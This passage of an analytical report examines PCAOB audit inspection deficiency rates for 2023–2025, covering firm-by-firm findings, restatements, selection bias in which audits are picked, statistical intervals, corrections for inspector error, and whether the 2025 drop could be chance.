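Firms also enter and leave these groups. The eight annually inspected non-affiliated firms in 2023 were Marcum, RSM US, Crowe, WithumSmith+Brown, Moss Adams, Baker Tilly, Cohen & Company and B F Borgers. In 2024, the SEC effectively shut down B F Borgers's public company practice for fraud, and the PCAOB replaced it with another firm in that year's group. The group's rate barely moved, from 53% to 52%, but its membership had changed. CBIZ then took over Marcum's business in late 2024, and Baker Tilly and Moss Adams merged in 2025. The fall to 18% may therefore partly reflect changes in membership, and only the individual firms' reports can show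 whether the firms that stayed improved.

The set of firms inspected on the three-year schedule changes each year, and most of those inspected in 2025 will not have been inspected in 2024. Their deficiency rate could therefore fall without any firm improving, because a better set of firms came up for inspection. The six US network firms are the only category in which the same firms appear in all three years, so their trend is the easiest to interpret.

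### Audits of broker-dealers

The PCAOB also inspects the auditors of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. It reports these results separately from the 23%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of inspected audits had faults in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the inspections covered 103 audits by 61 firms, and that the most common problems concerned revenue, the evaluation of audit results and journal entries.

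*PCAOB: Broker-dealer audits improve* (Hood, 2026) reports that the improvement was greatest among auditors with many broker-dealer clients. The 66% rate may not be quite comparable to the rates for public companies, because Bloomberg Tax counts audits that failed to meet US standards, which could include breaches too minor to leave an opinion unsupported. But the rate is so high that a difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The PCAOB has run these inspections under an interim program and proposed a permanent one in November 2026.

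### Results from other countries

Inspection results have worsened slightly worldwide. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members, including the PCAOB, each year about their inspections of the six largest audit networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of the inspected audits of listed companies had at least one finding in the 2025 survey, up from 34% in 2024. The rate had fallen from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 before rising.

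The closest PCAOB figures are 13% for the six networks' US members and 26% for their members elsewhere. Both are lower than 35%, but that does not prove that audits are better in the United States or that the PCAOB is more lenient. Each regulator in the survey chooses which audits to inspect, and one that inspects only the riskiest will find more problems than one that picks many at random. Regulators also differ in how serious a problem has to be before they report it.

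In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency of some kind in about 75% of the audits they reviewed, whether they had chosen them by risk or at random. The PCAOB reported a rate of 38% because it counted only audits with deficiencies that met the threshold for Part I.A of its inspection reports. Many of the deficiencies belonged in Part I.B or Part I.C instead.

Canada's rate for 2025 was the same as the PCAOB's. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB, 2026) inspected 120 audit files and identified significant findings in 23% of them, down from 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. Most of the Canadian improvement therefore came in 2024, a year before the largest fall in the United States. CPAB decides for itself which findings are significant and inspects a different mix of firms and companies, so the matching rates don't mean that auditors in the two countries perform equally well.

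The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has graded audits as good or as needing limited improvements, improvements, or significant improvements. Its headline figure is the share of audits in the top two grades. The share in the bottom two is not equivalent to a PCAOB deficiency rate, because an FRC inspector can decide that an audit needs improvements without concluding that the opinion was unsupported, as a Part I.A finding requires.

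## What a finding shows about the opinion and the accounts

Few Part I.A findings include proof that the accounts were wrong. Of the 39 audits with findings at the six US global network firms in 2025, the PCAOB put one in its "incorrect opinion" class. Whether the other 38 were bad audits depends on what evidence was missing and how reliable the inspectors' judgment is.

### The severity classes

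The table shows the count for each class in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and in its reports on the other five firms. The last column, which overlaps with the classes, shows the number of audits where the finding concerned only the ICFR opinion.

| Firm | Audits with findings | Incorrect opinion | Multiple deficiencies | Single deficiency | ICFR opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
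| Deloitte | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EY | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| KPMG | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| PwC | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| BDO | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grant Thornton | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **All six** | 39 | 1 | 26 | 12 | 6 |

Two-thirds of these audits had multiple deficiencies, but they weren't necessarily the worst audits, because one mistake can produce several deficiencies. An auditor who has tested a company's controls and found them reliable may check a smaller sample of transactions. If the test of controls was inadequate, that sample is too small as well. In one audit, Deloitte did not test any controls over the prices that some business units used to record revenue. Inspectors listed the missing tests and the resulting undersized sample as two deficiencies.

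The same class includes much worse cases. The PCAOB (2026) listed 15 gaps in Grant Thornton's work on a single technology company's acquisition and revenue. In both of PwC's single-deficiency audits, PwC had missed an actual error in the notes to the accounts. The order of the audits within each class is a better guide to severity, because the PCAOB generally lists the more significant cases first.

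### Findings about controls alone

Fifteen of the 39 audits had findings only on the accounts, 18 on both the accounts and the controls, and six only on the controls. In those six, inspectors did not conclude that the auditor lacked evidence for the accounts.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) includes three of the six. In one, KPMG had not tested any controls over whether certain inventory existed. An auditor can get good evidence for the accounts by counting the goods in a warehouse and still have no basis for saying that the company's own checks would catch a shortfall. In another, KPMG relied on the work of a lender's internal reviewers, who were supposed to check the risk ratings of its commercial loans, without taking into account that they had not finished.

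Leaving out the controls-only findings would lower the Big Four's 2025 deficiency rate from 8% to 6%. KPMG's rate would fall from 13% to 8%, just below PwC's 9%. Someone who cares mainly about whether the accounts had proper support would therefore rank KPMG ahead of PwC instead of behind it, although the gap between them is a single audit.

### One restatement in 312 audits

The audit profession's Center for Audit Quality stresses that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The figure matches the PCAOB's reports but excludes a second restatement, which the PCAOB did not attribute to its inspection.

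The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) describes the restatement that the Center counts. A health care company planned to sell some business units and had to estimate its losses on them. For certain groups of assets, it broke accounting rules by valuing some items at less than zero or recording a loss larger than the group's book value. BDO had tested the company's review of these figures and missed the problem. In connection with the inspection, the company restated its accounts, and BDO changed its ICFR opinion to adverse, meaning that the controls were not effective.

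The other restatement involved an industrial company that PwC audited. The company had wrongly classified its convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, as a long-term liability. Inspectors faulted PwC for missing the error, and the company restated its accounts to correct it. The PCAOB (2026) describes the restatement as unrelated to its review, so it put the audit in the "multiple deficiencies" class.

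In three more audits, the auditor missed errors in the notes to the accounts. Two PwC clients misstated how much revenue they still expected from existing contracts, and a Grant Thornton client left out amounts it owed to related parties, such as insiders. One of the PwC clients and the Grant Thornton client corrected the errors in later filings without restating. The PCAOB mentions no correction by the other PwC client.

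The restatement rate depends on the denominator. One restatement is 0.3% of the audits inspected, 2.6% of those with findings, and 3% of the 33 whose findings concerned the accounts. Including the PwC client that restated would double each figure. Counting all five known errors would raise the 3% figure to 15%.

The Center adds that restatements have been in single digits in recent years, which also matches the PCAOB's reports. The table counts only corrections that the PCAOB linked to its inspections.

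| Inspections of the six firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits inspected | 287 | 312 | 312 | 911 |
| Audits with findings | 99 | 81 | 39 | 219 |
| Audits followed by a restatement | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Audits where the firm revised at least one opinion | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

In six of the ten audits with a revised opinion, the firm changed only its opinion on controls. A count of restatements alone would therefore miss more than half of the opinions that inspections showed to be wrong. EY performed four of the ten audits, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). BDO performed four and PwC two.

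Restatements were also rare over a longer period. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, cites the Center's analysis of 4,668 audits inspected from 2009 to 2022 at US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Inspectors found 1,451 of them deficient, and 37 resulted in a "Big R" restatement, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. That is 0.8% of the inspected audits, or 2.5% of the deficient ones if all 37 were among them.

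### Why few restatements settle so little

The audit profession takes these numbers as a sign that findings mostly concern documentation or differences of judgment and seldom affect the accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *The State of Audit Quality*. They find that material restatements have been rare since 2007 relative to a commonly used 5% threshold for the risk of a misstatement, and seem to be getting rarer. The market value lost around their disclosure was about 2.5 basis points of average market value a year, or $25 for every $100,000 invested. They conclude that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate, and contrast this with a PCAOB chair's description of the 46% deficiency rate as "unacceptably high".

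This is good evidence that most audited accounts contain no material error that anyone later discovers. It is much weaker evidence that the missing audit work didn't matter. The hypothetical auditor who signed 100 opinions without opening a file was right about 97 of them. If proper audits had caught the errors at two of the other three companies, 99 of the 100 published accounts would have been right. Proper audits would therefore raise the success rate by only two percentage points, so a high rate is weak evidence that the auditor did the work. Companies may also keep better books because they expect an audit.

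The NACD article goes further and claims that inspections have confirmed the large firms' opinions 99% of the time. But the 99% is the share of inspected audits that did not result in a Big R restatement, and inspectors see too little of an audit to confirm an opinion.

A restatement also requires someone to find the error. The five errors in the 2025 reports all involved breaches of accounting or disclosure rules, which inspectors could often recognize from the audit file and the published accounts. In the other 28 audits with findings on the accounts, inspectors described evidence the auditor lacked but could not collect it themselves. If the pump-maker had invented ten customers and its auditor had never written to them, an inspector would see that the letters were missing but not that the customers didn't exist.

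An auditor who goes back to do the missing work might discover the fraud. If firms do this work thoroughly, a restatement rate of 2% or 3% per finding is evidence that errors are rare. If they do it superficially, that rate is only a minimum for the error rate. The inspection reports don't show what most firms found when they went back.

### Paperwork, judgment and hindsight

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes the audit profession as "harshly critical" of the inspection program, citing research by Johnson, Keune and Winchel. Three common objections are that inspectors mistake poor notes for poor auditing, that they substitute their own judgment for the auditor's, and that they judge with hindsight.

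The 2025 reports give limited support to the objection about notes. In at least 24 of the 39 audits, inspectors concluded that the firm had left something entirely untested, such as a control, a set of data or part of an account. For example, one EY client had recorded no deferred tax on certain foreign profits because it considered them permanently reinvested abroad. EY asked managers about the plans for those profits but did no other work to check the evidence for those plans.

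Some of the 24 audit teams may have done work that they failed to record and could not prove later. But the PCAOB does not count breaches that concern only the completeness or timing of the audit file in the deficiency rate. It lists them separately in Part I.B, where BDO, EY, Grant Thornton and KPMG each had at least one in 2025.

KPMG's audit of a financial company that held certain assets for its customers had gaps in the testing itself, which better notes would not have fixed. The company could reach the assets only with passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG tested transactions that the company made with the devices after the financial year ended, but did not establish that the company had access to the devices and passwords at year-end. KPMG also did not test any controls against loss or misuse of the devices and passwords.

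The objection about judgment is stronger. In one case, an energy company bought oil and gas properties whose value depended on how much they would produce. PwC questioned the company's specialists, performed some analytical checks and tested past production at properties already in operation. Inspectors wanted more work on the forecast assumptions that, in the PCAOB's words, "appeared to the inspection team to be significant". A competent auditor might reasonably disagree about which assumptions were significant or how much testing they needed.

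Hindsight, in the sense of knowing that the accounts turned out to be wrong, can't explain many of these findings. The PCAOB mentions a restatement in only two of the 39 cases, and in BDO's case the company discovered the error in connection with the inspection. Inspectors do have a milder advantage, because they can concentrate on a few difficult areas where auditors often go wrong, without the deadline that the audit team faced.

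### Comparisons with other signs of quality

*The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* points out that investors can't observe audit quality directly. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of it. If findings identify poor audits, they should tend to occur alongside other signs of poor work.

Aobdia (2019), in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?*, tested this by comparing 15 academic measures of audit quality with two confidential datasets, one of PCAOB inspection results for individual audits and one of results from audit firms' internal inspections. Only three measures were significantly associated with both sets of results: whether the client restated its accounts, whether its earnings just reached or exceeded zero, and the audit fee.

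The link between deficient audits and restatements is evidence that inspectors do more than penalize untidy files. If they only did that, there would be little reason for deficient audits and accounting errors to go together. But a link across many audits doesn't mean that a restatement is likely after any particular finding, and the 2023–2025 reports show that restatements after findings are rare.

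In an earlier version of the study, Aobdia found that publicly available measures, even together, predicted Part I findings poorly. He suggests this may be because most of them reflect both the company's reporting and the auditor's work.

In the same version, Aobdia found that audits with a "going concern" opinion, which warns that the client may not survive, were more likely to have a Part I finding. This casts doubt on earlier research that treated such opinions as a sign of high audit quality. He attributes the result to a "disclaimer effect", which would fit auditors doing less work once they have warned investors. The difficulty of auditing a failing company could also contribute.

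Audit firms' internal inspections also offer a test of whether ratings reflect real work. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that audit teams can often predict which audits their firm will inspect and put more effort into them. The extra effort made a favorable rating more likely, and some evidence showed that the clients' financial reporting improved in the same year. This suggests that the ratings depend on more than how the work is presented, although PCAOB inspectors may apply different standards.

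### Would a second inspector agree?

There appears to be no published study that directly tests PCAOB inspectors' judgment by having two teams examine the same files without seeing each other's conclusions. Aobdia's study shows that PCAOB and internal inspection results are related to some of the same measures, but it does not show that two inspectors would reach the same conclusion about a given audit.

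The PCAOB's internal review probably removes some eccentric judgments, but reviewers who already know the first team's conclusion are not independent of it. Both the regulator and the profession think inspections could be more consistent. In 2024, PCAOB staff carried out certain procedures on every inspected audit to make inspections more consistent and comparable, and the Center for Audit Quality has called for greater consistency.

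A high rate of agreement between inspectors can overstate how consistently they identify deficient audits. Suppose two teams read the same 100 files and each finds 23 deficient. If they chose those files at random, they would still agree on about 65 of the 100 on average, mostly because both would pass most files. If they agreed on 80, they would both find the same 13 files deficient, but each team would pass ten of the 23 files that the other found deficient. The PCAOB could find out how its own teams compare by having a second team inspect a few dozen files.

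Disagreements probably affect clean results more than published findings. Firms can contest suspected deficiencies but have no reason to object when an inspector finds none, so a published finding has received more scrutiny than a clean result.

### What one finding justifies believing

Suppose a member of the pump-maker's audit committee learns that the company's audit had a single deficiency. The auditor used a sales report from the company's software without testing its accuracy. The committee member can reasonably believe that the auditor lacked an adequate basis for approving revenue. Until the auditor tests the report, the signed opinion adds little to management's word on the sales figures that depend on it.

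A finding does not mean that revenue is probably wrong. At the six large firms, inspections led to a revised opinion in about 5% of the audits with findings from 2023 to 2025. The true share of wrong opinions may be higher, because some errors remain hidden and companies correct others without any link to the inspection, but the data don't suggest that most unsupported opinions are wrong.

One finding is also a weak basis for judging the rest of the audit or the firm, since inspectors read only part of the file and another team might have reached a different conclusion. If the finding had concerned only the ICFR opinion, the committee member would need to doubt the assurance about controls and ask which errors those controls were meant to stop. In the revenue case, the most useful question for the auditor is whether the sales report turned out to be accurate.

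## From inspected audits to all audits

In 2025, inspectors found unsupported opinions in 20 of the 256 Big Four audits they examined, or 8%. That rate does not necessarily apply to all Big Four audits. The PCAOB warns in its reports that its selection "does not constitute a representative sample" of a firm's audits, and the Center for Audit Quality gives much the same warning.

Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, which should make the deficiency rate they find higher than the rate for all audits. But they read only a few parts of each audit, which lowers the rate they find because they miss any deficiencies in the other parts. The published data allow a rough estimate of the effect of picking risky audits, but are much less useful for estimating how many deficiencies inspectors miss.

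### How inspectors pick audits

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. They look for companies whose accounts are more likely to contain a material error, and they also consider the industry, the company's market value, economic trends and earlier inspection results. In 2024, the PCAOB emphasized regional banks, companies that had made acquisitions, technology companies with complicated revenue and companies with large holdings of digital assets, among others. Some of these criteria have little to do with bad auditing. An inspector may choose a very large company because an error there would hurt more investors, even if its auditor is excellent.

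Inspectors pick a smaller number of audits at random, so that no audit team can be sure of escaping inspection. The target team picks a few more to study particular topics. In 2025 these included cash flow statements and audits led by another firm, in which the inspected firm did only part of the work.

The table shows how inspectors selected the audits they reviewed in 2025 at each of the six US global network firms, and how the findings were distributed across the types of selection. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) and its reports on the other five firms give the number of findings among the risk-based picks but do not divide the rest between random and target-team picks.

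| Firm | Risk-based picks | Random picks | Target-team picks | Findings in risk-based picks | Findings in all other picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 48 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| EY | 48 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| KPMG | 48 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| PwC | 48 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Big Four together** | 192 | 48 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| BDO | 22 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Grant Thornton | 20 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| **All six together** | 234 | 59 | 19 | 36 | 3 |

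The PCAOB selected three-quarters of the inspected Big Four audits based on risk, and those audits produced 19 of the 20 findings. The deficiency rate was 10% among the risk-based selections and under 2% among the other 64 audits.

At some smaller firms, inspectors pick no audits at random. The PCAOB's *2024 Inspection BDO LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed three audits by the British member of the BDO network and chose them based on risk. If that is common among firms on the three-year schedule, the 23% rate for all inspected firms is even harder to extend to uninspected audits than the Big Four's 8%.

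### Random picks compared with risky ones

In their update on the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff expected Part I.A findings in about 19% of the randomly selected audits and 37% of those selected for risk. A year earlier the figures were nearly equal, at 39% and 40%.

These percentages probably don't cover every firm, because the staff's estimate of the overall deficiency rate for 2024 was 39%. That is higher than the rate for either group, and target-team picks are too few to account for the difference. The percentages most likely cover only the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, because it publishes the mix of selection methods only for those firms. From 2022 to 2024, 16% to 21% of those firms' inspected audits were random picks.

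The reports on the six global network firms allow a similar comparison through 2025. The last row of the table gives the lowest and highest number of findings that could have come from the random picks. At BDO in 2025, for example, two findings came from outside the risk-based group. The target team had picked only one audit at BDO, so at least one of the two findings must have come from a random pick.

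| Six US global network firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based picks with findings | 79 of 213 (37%) | 72 of 234 (31%) | 36 of 234 (15%) |
| All other picks with findings | 20 of 74 (27%) | 9 of 78 (12%) | 3 of 78 (4%) |
| Random picks with findings (possible range) | 5 to 20 of 51 (10% to 39%) | 1 to 9 of 59 (2% to 15%) | 1 to 3 of 59 (2% to 5%) |

Audits selected for risk had the higher rate in all three years. If the selection method made no difference, a gap as large as 2025's would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. The gap in 2023 was small enough that chance could explain it.

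BDO's results suggest one reason the gap was small that year. When nearly every audit at a firm is deficient, picking the risky ones can't raise the rate much. According to the PCAOB, inspectors had findings in 19 of the 22 BDO audits they picked by risk in 2023, and in six of the seven others they inspected.

If the Big Four audits that inspectors did not review in 2025 resembled the ones they reviewed for reasons other than risk, the share of all Big Four opinions lacking sufficient evidence would be closer to 2% than 8%. But that estimate is based on a single finding in 64 audits and on two assumptions about how inspectors work.

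One assumption is that inspectors read random picks as thoroughly as risky ones. They may well, but an audit of a simple company has fewer difficult areas to read. The other assumption is that every audit has a similar chance of being a random pick. The PCAOB says it uses random picks to be unpredictable, and it does not publish how it draws them. It takes 12 a year from each Big Four firm regardless of how many clients the firm has, so an audit is less likely to be picked if the firm has more clients.

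### The parts nobody reads

Even a random sample of audits would not show how many opinions were unsupported, because inspectors don't read whole audits. Their coverage is uneven, as shown below for the five areas they examined most often in Deloitte's 64 inspected audits in 2025.

| Area of the audit | Audits in which inspectors examined it | Share of the 64 | Audits with a deficiency in it |
|---|---|---|---|
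| Revenue and related accounts | 51 | 80% | 3 |
| Inventory | 22 | 34% | 0 |
| Goodwill and intangible assets | 15 | 23% | 0 |
| Long-lived assets | 10 | 16% | 0 |
| Business combinations | 9 | 14% | 0 |

Inspectors did not examine revenue in 13 of the Deloitte audits. They found revenue deficiencies in 6% of the other 51. At the same rate, the 13 would add less than one deficient audit, so incomplete revenue coverage is a minor problem here.

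Inventory is harder to judge. Some of the 42 audits in which inspectors did not review it were probably of companies with little or no inventory, such as banks. For the rest, it is only mildly reassuring that inspectors found no deficiencies in the 22 audits where they did review inventory, because a true deficiency rate of up to about 15% could plausibly produce none in a sample that small.

Inspectors sometimes examine parts of an audit that they usually skip. PCAOB staff call these "non-traditional" focus areas, and they tend to be more routine, such as accruals, debt, equity and expenses. The PCAOB found a deficiency in 14% of the non-traditional areas it examined in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and expected all of these deficiencies to appear in Part I.A. When inspectors examined revenue in audits by the six global network firms in 2024, they found revenue deficiencies in 16% of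 those audits. The two sets of figures may cover different firms, but serious problems clearly occur in the routine areas too.

Inspectors would find deficiencies in more audits if they read every important area, but how many more depends on whether deficiencies cluster in the same audits. Suppose every audit has six important areas, each with a 4% chance of a serious deficiency, which is close to the Big Four's 2025 rate for revenue. If deficiencies occur independently, inspectors will find at least one in about 8% of audits when they read two areas and in about 22% when they read all six.

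That is probably too pessimistic, because inspectors try to read the areas most likely to be deficient. If the four unread areas each had a 1% chance of a deficiency instead of 4%, reading all six areas would find deficiencies in about 11% of audits. If deficiencies occurred only in audits that were bad throughout, reading two areas would catch nearly all of them, and the rate would stay near 8%. The public reports don't include any audit that inspectors read in full, so we can't tell from them which estimate is closest.

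The "true rate" therefore has at least two meanings. It can mean the share of all audits in which inspectors would make a finding if they inspected every audit the way they inspect the ones they select. For the Big Four in 2025, that share was probably below 8%. It can also mean the share of all audits with a serious gap anywhere in the evidence, which must be at least as high and could be several times higher.

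### How precise the rates are

Even with random selection, a rate from a small number of audits is imprecise because of chance. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this imprecision. If someone drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest method adds and subtracts a margin on either side of the observed rate. It works badly for small counts. For Deloitte's three findings in 64 audits, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. With q for the observed rate, n for the number of audits and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

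(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result in 2025 | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, 20 of 256 | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| Deloitte or EY, 3 of 64 | 5% | 2% to 13% |
| KPMG, 8 of 64 | 13% | 6% to 23% |

KPMG's observed rate was more than twice Deloitte's, but their intervals overlap between about 6% and 13%. One year of inspections is too little to say with confidence which firm audits better, and inspectors may also have picked harder audits at one of them.

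The formula assumes random sampling, but three-quarters of the 256 audits were not chosen at random. The 5% to 12% interval is best read as how much the rate might have varied by chance if inspectors had picked a different set of audits in the same way. It doesn't allow for the bias from picking risky audits or from leaving parts of them unread, so the rate for all Big Four audits could easily lie outside it.

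Using only the random picks would remove the selection bias, but there are so few that the interval is wide. At most one of the 48 random picks at the Big Four in 2025 had a finding. One in 48 gives an interval of about 0.4% to 11%, which suggests a low rate but doesn't rule out 8%. None of the 12 random picks at Deloitte had a finding, but the interval still reaches 24%.

### Limits for one firm's clients

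We can set limits on a firm's overall rate without assuming that inspectors chose audits at random. We count the audits with known results, then consider the best and worst cases for the rest.

Deloitte had 901 SEC-registered clients in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four lose share of SEC audits*. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) gives a later count of 926, but the 2024 figure is closer in time to the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025. It is only an approximate denominator, because the PCAOB may count audits differently and Deloitte was not the lead auditor in two of the 64 inspected audits.

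Inspectors found deficiencies in three of Deloitte's 901 audits and none in 61 others, and they did not inspect the remaining 837. The deficiency rate was 0.3% if all 837 would have passed inspection, and 93% (840 audits) if all would have failed. The inspection results alone therefore show only that the rate was between 0.3% and 93%. The upper figure is implausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the uninspected audits.

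Inspectors looked for audits likely to have problems, so it is natural to assume that uninspected audits are no worse than inspected ones. Under that assumption, the deficiency rate among the 837 uninspected audits is at most 3 in 64, and the limits on the rate for all audits narrow to 0.3% and 4.7%, or between three and about 42 deficient audits.

| Assumption about Deloitte's 837 uninspected audits | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
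|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 93% |
| No worse than the inspected audits | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The assumption is reasonable, and the combined results for the six firms support it, but it can fail for a particular firm and year. In 2024, the PCAOB had findings in seven of the 48 PwC audits it picked by risk (15%) and in three of the 16 others (19%). These numbers are too small to prove that PwC's ordinary audits were worse than its risky ones, but they do show that a firm's riskiest clients don't always get its worst audits. A firm may give such clients its best partners and most of its specialists, and leave routine work to less experienced teams.

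Both sets of limits also depend on the inspectors' results being correct and complete. If some of the 61 audits without findings had serious gaps in parts the inspectors did not read, more of Deloitte's opinions were unsupported than either calculation allows.

### Correcting for inspectors' mistakes

Inspectors can miss a deficiency even in an area they review, and they can report one where the evidence was sufficient. The correction doctors use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test also applies here.

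Two numbers describe how reliable the inspectors are. Sensitivity, or Se, is the chance that they make a finding when an audit really is deficient. Specificity, or Sp, is the chance that they make none when the audit is sound. If p is the true deficiency rate among the inspected audits, the observed rate q consists of the deficient audits they catch and the sound audits they wrongly fault:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

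Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The reports on these firms don't include values of Se and Sp for PCAOB inspections, so the values used here are illustrative. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of deficient audits (Se = 0.6) and wrongly fault 2% of sound ones (Sp = 0.98). An observed rate of 8% then implies a true rate of (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.58, or about 10%. An observed rate of 20%, the Big Four's rate in 2024, implies a true rate of about 31%.

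In the 8% case, about 103 of 1,000 audits are deficient, and inspectors catch 62 of them. They also wrongly fault 18 of the 897 sound audits. More than a fifth of the resulting 80 findings are therefore mistaken, and 41 deficient audits pass. The wrong findings partly offset the missed deficiencies, so a rate can be nearly right even when many of the individual results are wrong.

Different assumptions give very different answers.

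| Assumed Se | Assumed Sp | True rate if inspectors observe 8% | True rate if inspectors observe 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 16% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 5% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0% | 23% |

Inspections are more likely to have low sensitivity than low specificity. Inspectors read only a few areas of each audit, so they can miss deficiencies elsewhere, however careful they are. Specificity should be high, because firms can contest a suspected deficiency several times before it becomes a finding. But small changes in specificity matter when the observed rate is low. If inspectors wrongly faulted 8% of sound audits, those mistakes could account for the Big Four's entire 2025 rate.

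The formula corrects the rate only for the audits that inspectors read. Applying it to the 8% gives a better estimate for those 256 audits but leaves the selection bias in place. Applying it to the random picks would, in principle, correct for both inspector error and selection bias. But one finding in 48 is a rate of about 2%, and with a specificity of 0.98 inspectors would report that many even if every audit were sound. The calculation also assumes that Se and Sp are the same for every audit. If inspectors look harder at audits they already consider risky, Se will be higher for those audits, and part of the gap between risky and random picks will reflect the inspectors' effort.

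### Data that would settle the rate

The PCAOB already knows which audits it picked at random, so it could improve these estimates with almost no extra work by publishing the results of those picks separately for each firm. Readers would also need to know how many audits were eligible and how the PCAOB drew the sample. If the list it drew from left out small companies, for example, the random picks would provide little evidence about their audits.

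The samples would still be small. To measure a Big Four rate of about 8% to within three percentage points, the PCAOB would need a little over 300 random picks, which is more than all the Big Four audits it inspected in 2025. At the current 48 a year, collecting them would take more than six years, and the rate has changed too much from year to year to pool results over that long.

The PCAOB could estimate a firm's overall deficiency rate without more inspections by drawing audits at random within risk groups. Suppose a firm has 100 high-risk clients and 800 others. Inspectors draw 40 of the high-risk audits and find four deficient, then draw 24 of the others and find one. Pooling the two samples gives a rate of five in 64, or 8%. Weighting the groups by size gives about 5%, because the high-risk group's 10% rate applies to only 100 audits and the other group's 4% rate applies to 800. Inspectors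 would still spend most of their time on risky audits, and outsiders could make a fair estimate for the whole firm, though it would be rough because the larger group had only one finding.

Repeat inspections, in which a second team independently reads the same files, would help correct for inspectors' mistakes. Suppose the first team finds 20 deficient audits, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first team caught ten of the second team's 15, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of deficient audits and that the true total is about 30. This estimate assumes that neither team wrongly called an audit deficient and that the teams' misses were unrelated. Some deficiencies are hard for any team to spot, so the true total would probably be higher.

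PCAOB inspectors sometimes compare their inspections with a firm's internal ones. These comparisons would be more useful if the PCAOB published totals, though a firm's own inspectors may miss the same problems its auditors do. The PCAOB may also inspect a later audit of the same company to see whether the work has improved, but inspectors learn little about their own accuracy from a different year's audit.

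Neither remedy would measure what inspectors miss by reading only parts of an audit if the second team read the same parts as the first. To measure that, the PCAOB would have to read the whole file for some of its randomly selected audits. Even 50 complete readings would show whether the unread areas contain few of the serious deficiencies or most of them.

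## Whether the fall in 2025 reflects better audits or softer inspection

Between the 2024 and 2025 inspections, the Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, and EY's from 28% to 5%. A deficiency rate depends both on how well auditors work and on how much evidence inspectors demand. Suppose the pump-maker's auditor checks 25 invoices in each of two years. If inspectors call that too few in the first year and accept it in the second, the rate falls even though the audit hasn't changed.

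It is hard to believe that either better audits or softer inspection alone explains the fall. If audits had not improved, inspectors must have passed about three in five of the Big Four audits they would have faulted a year earlier, and five in six at EY. If inspection had not changed, the firms must have cut their serious deficiencies by those same proportions in one year.

### Could it be chance?

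On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer puts the chance that random variation explains the Big Four's fall at 1 in 14,000, and the chance that it explains EY's at 1 in 6,000. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the calculations and Kramer checked them, but he did not publish them.

The Big Four figure can be reproduced. Inspectors reviewed 511 Big Four audits over the two years and had findings in 70. Shuffle all 511 and deal 256 of them into a pile for 2025. On average the pile will contain 35 of the 70. It will contain 20 or fewer, as the real 2025 group did, about once in 13,500 deals. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. A quicker method divides the difference between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

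z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two years, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of audits, and p is the combined rate. The result is 3.9 for the Big Four and 3.6 for EY, and a normal distribution converts these into odds.

| | Audits with findings, 2024 | Audits with findings, 2025 | Kramer's figure | Exact test | Quicker method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 50 of 255 | 20 of 256 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 18,900 |
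| EY | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 5,800 |

Kramer's Big Four figure matches the exact test. His EY figure matches the quicker method, which is less reliable when one year has only three findings. He also singled out EY because its rate fell furthest. The chance that at least one of four firms would show such a fall by luck is roughly 1 in 900.

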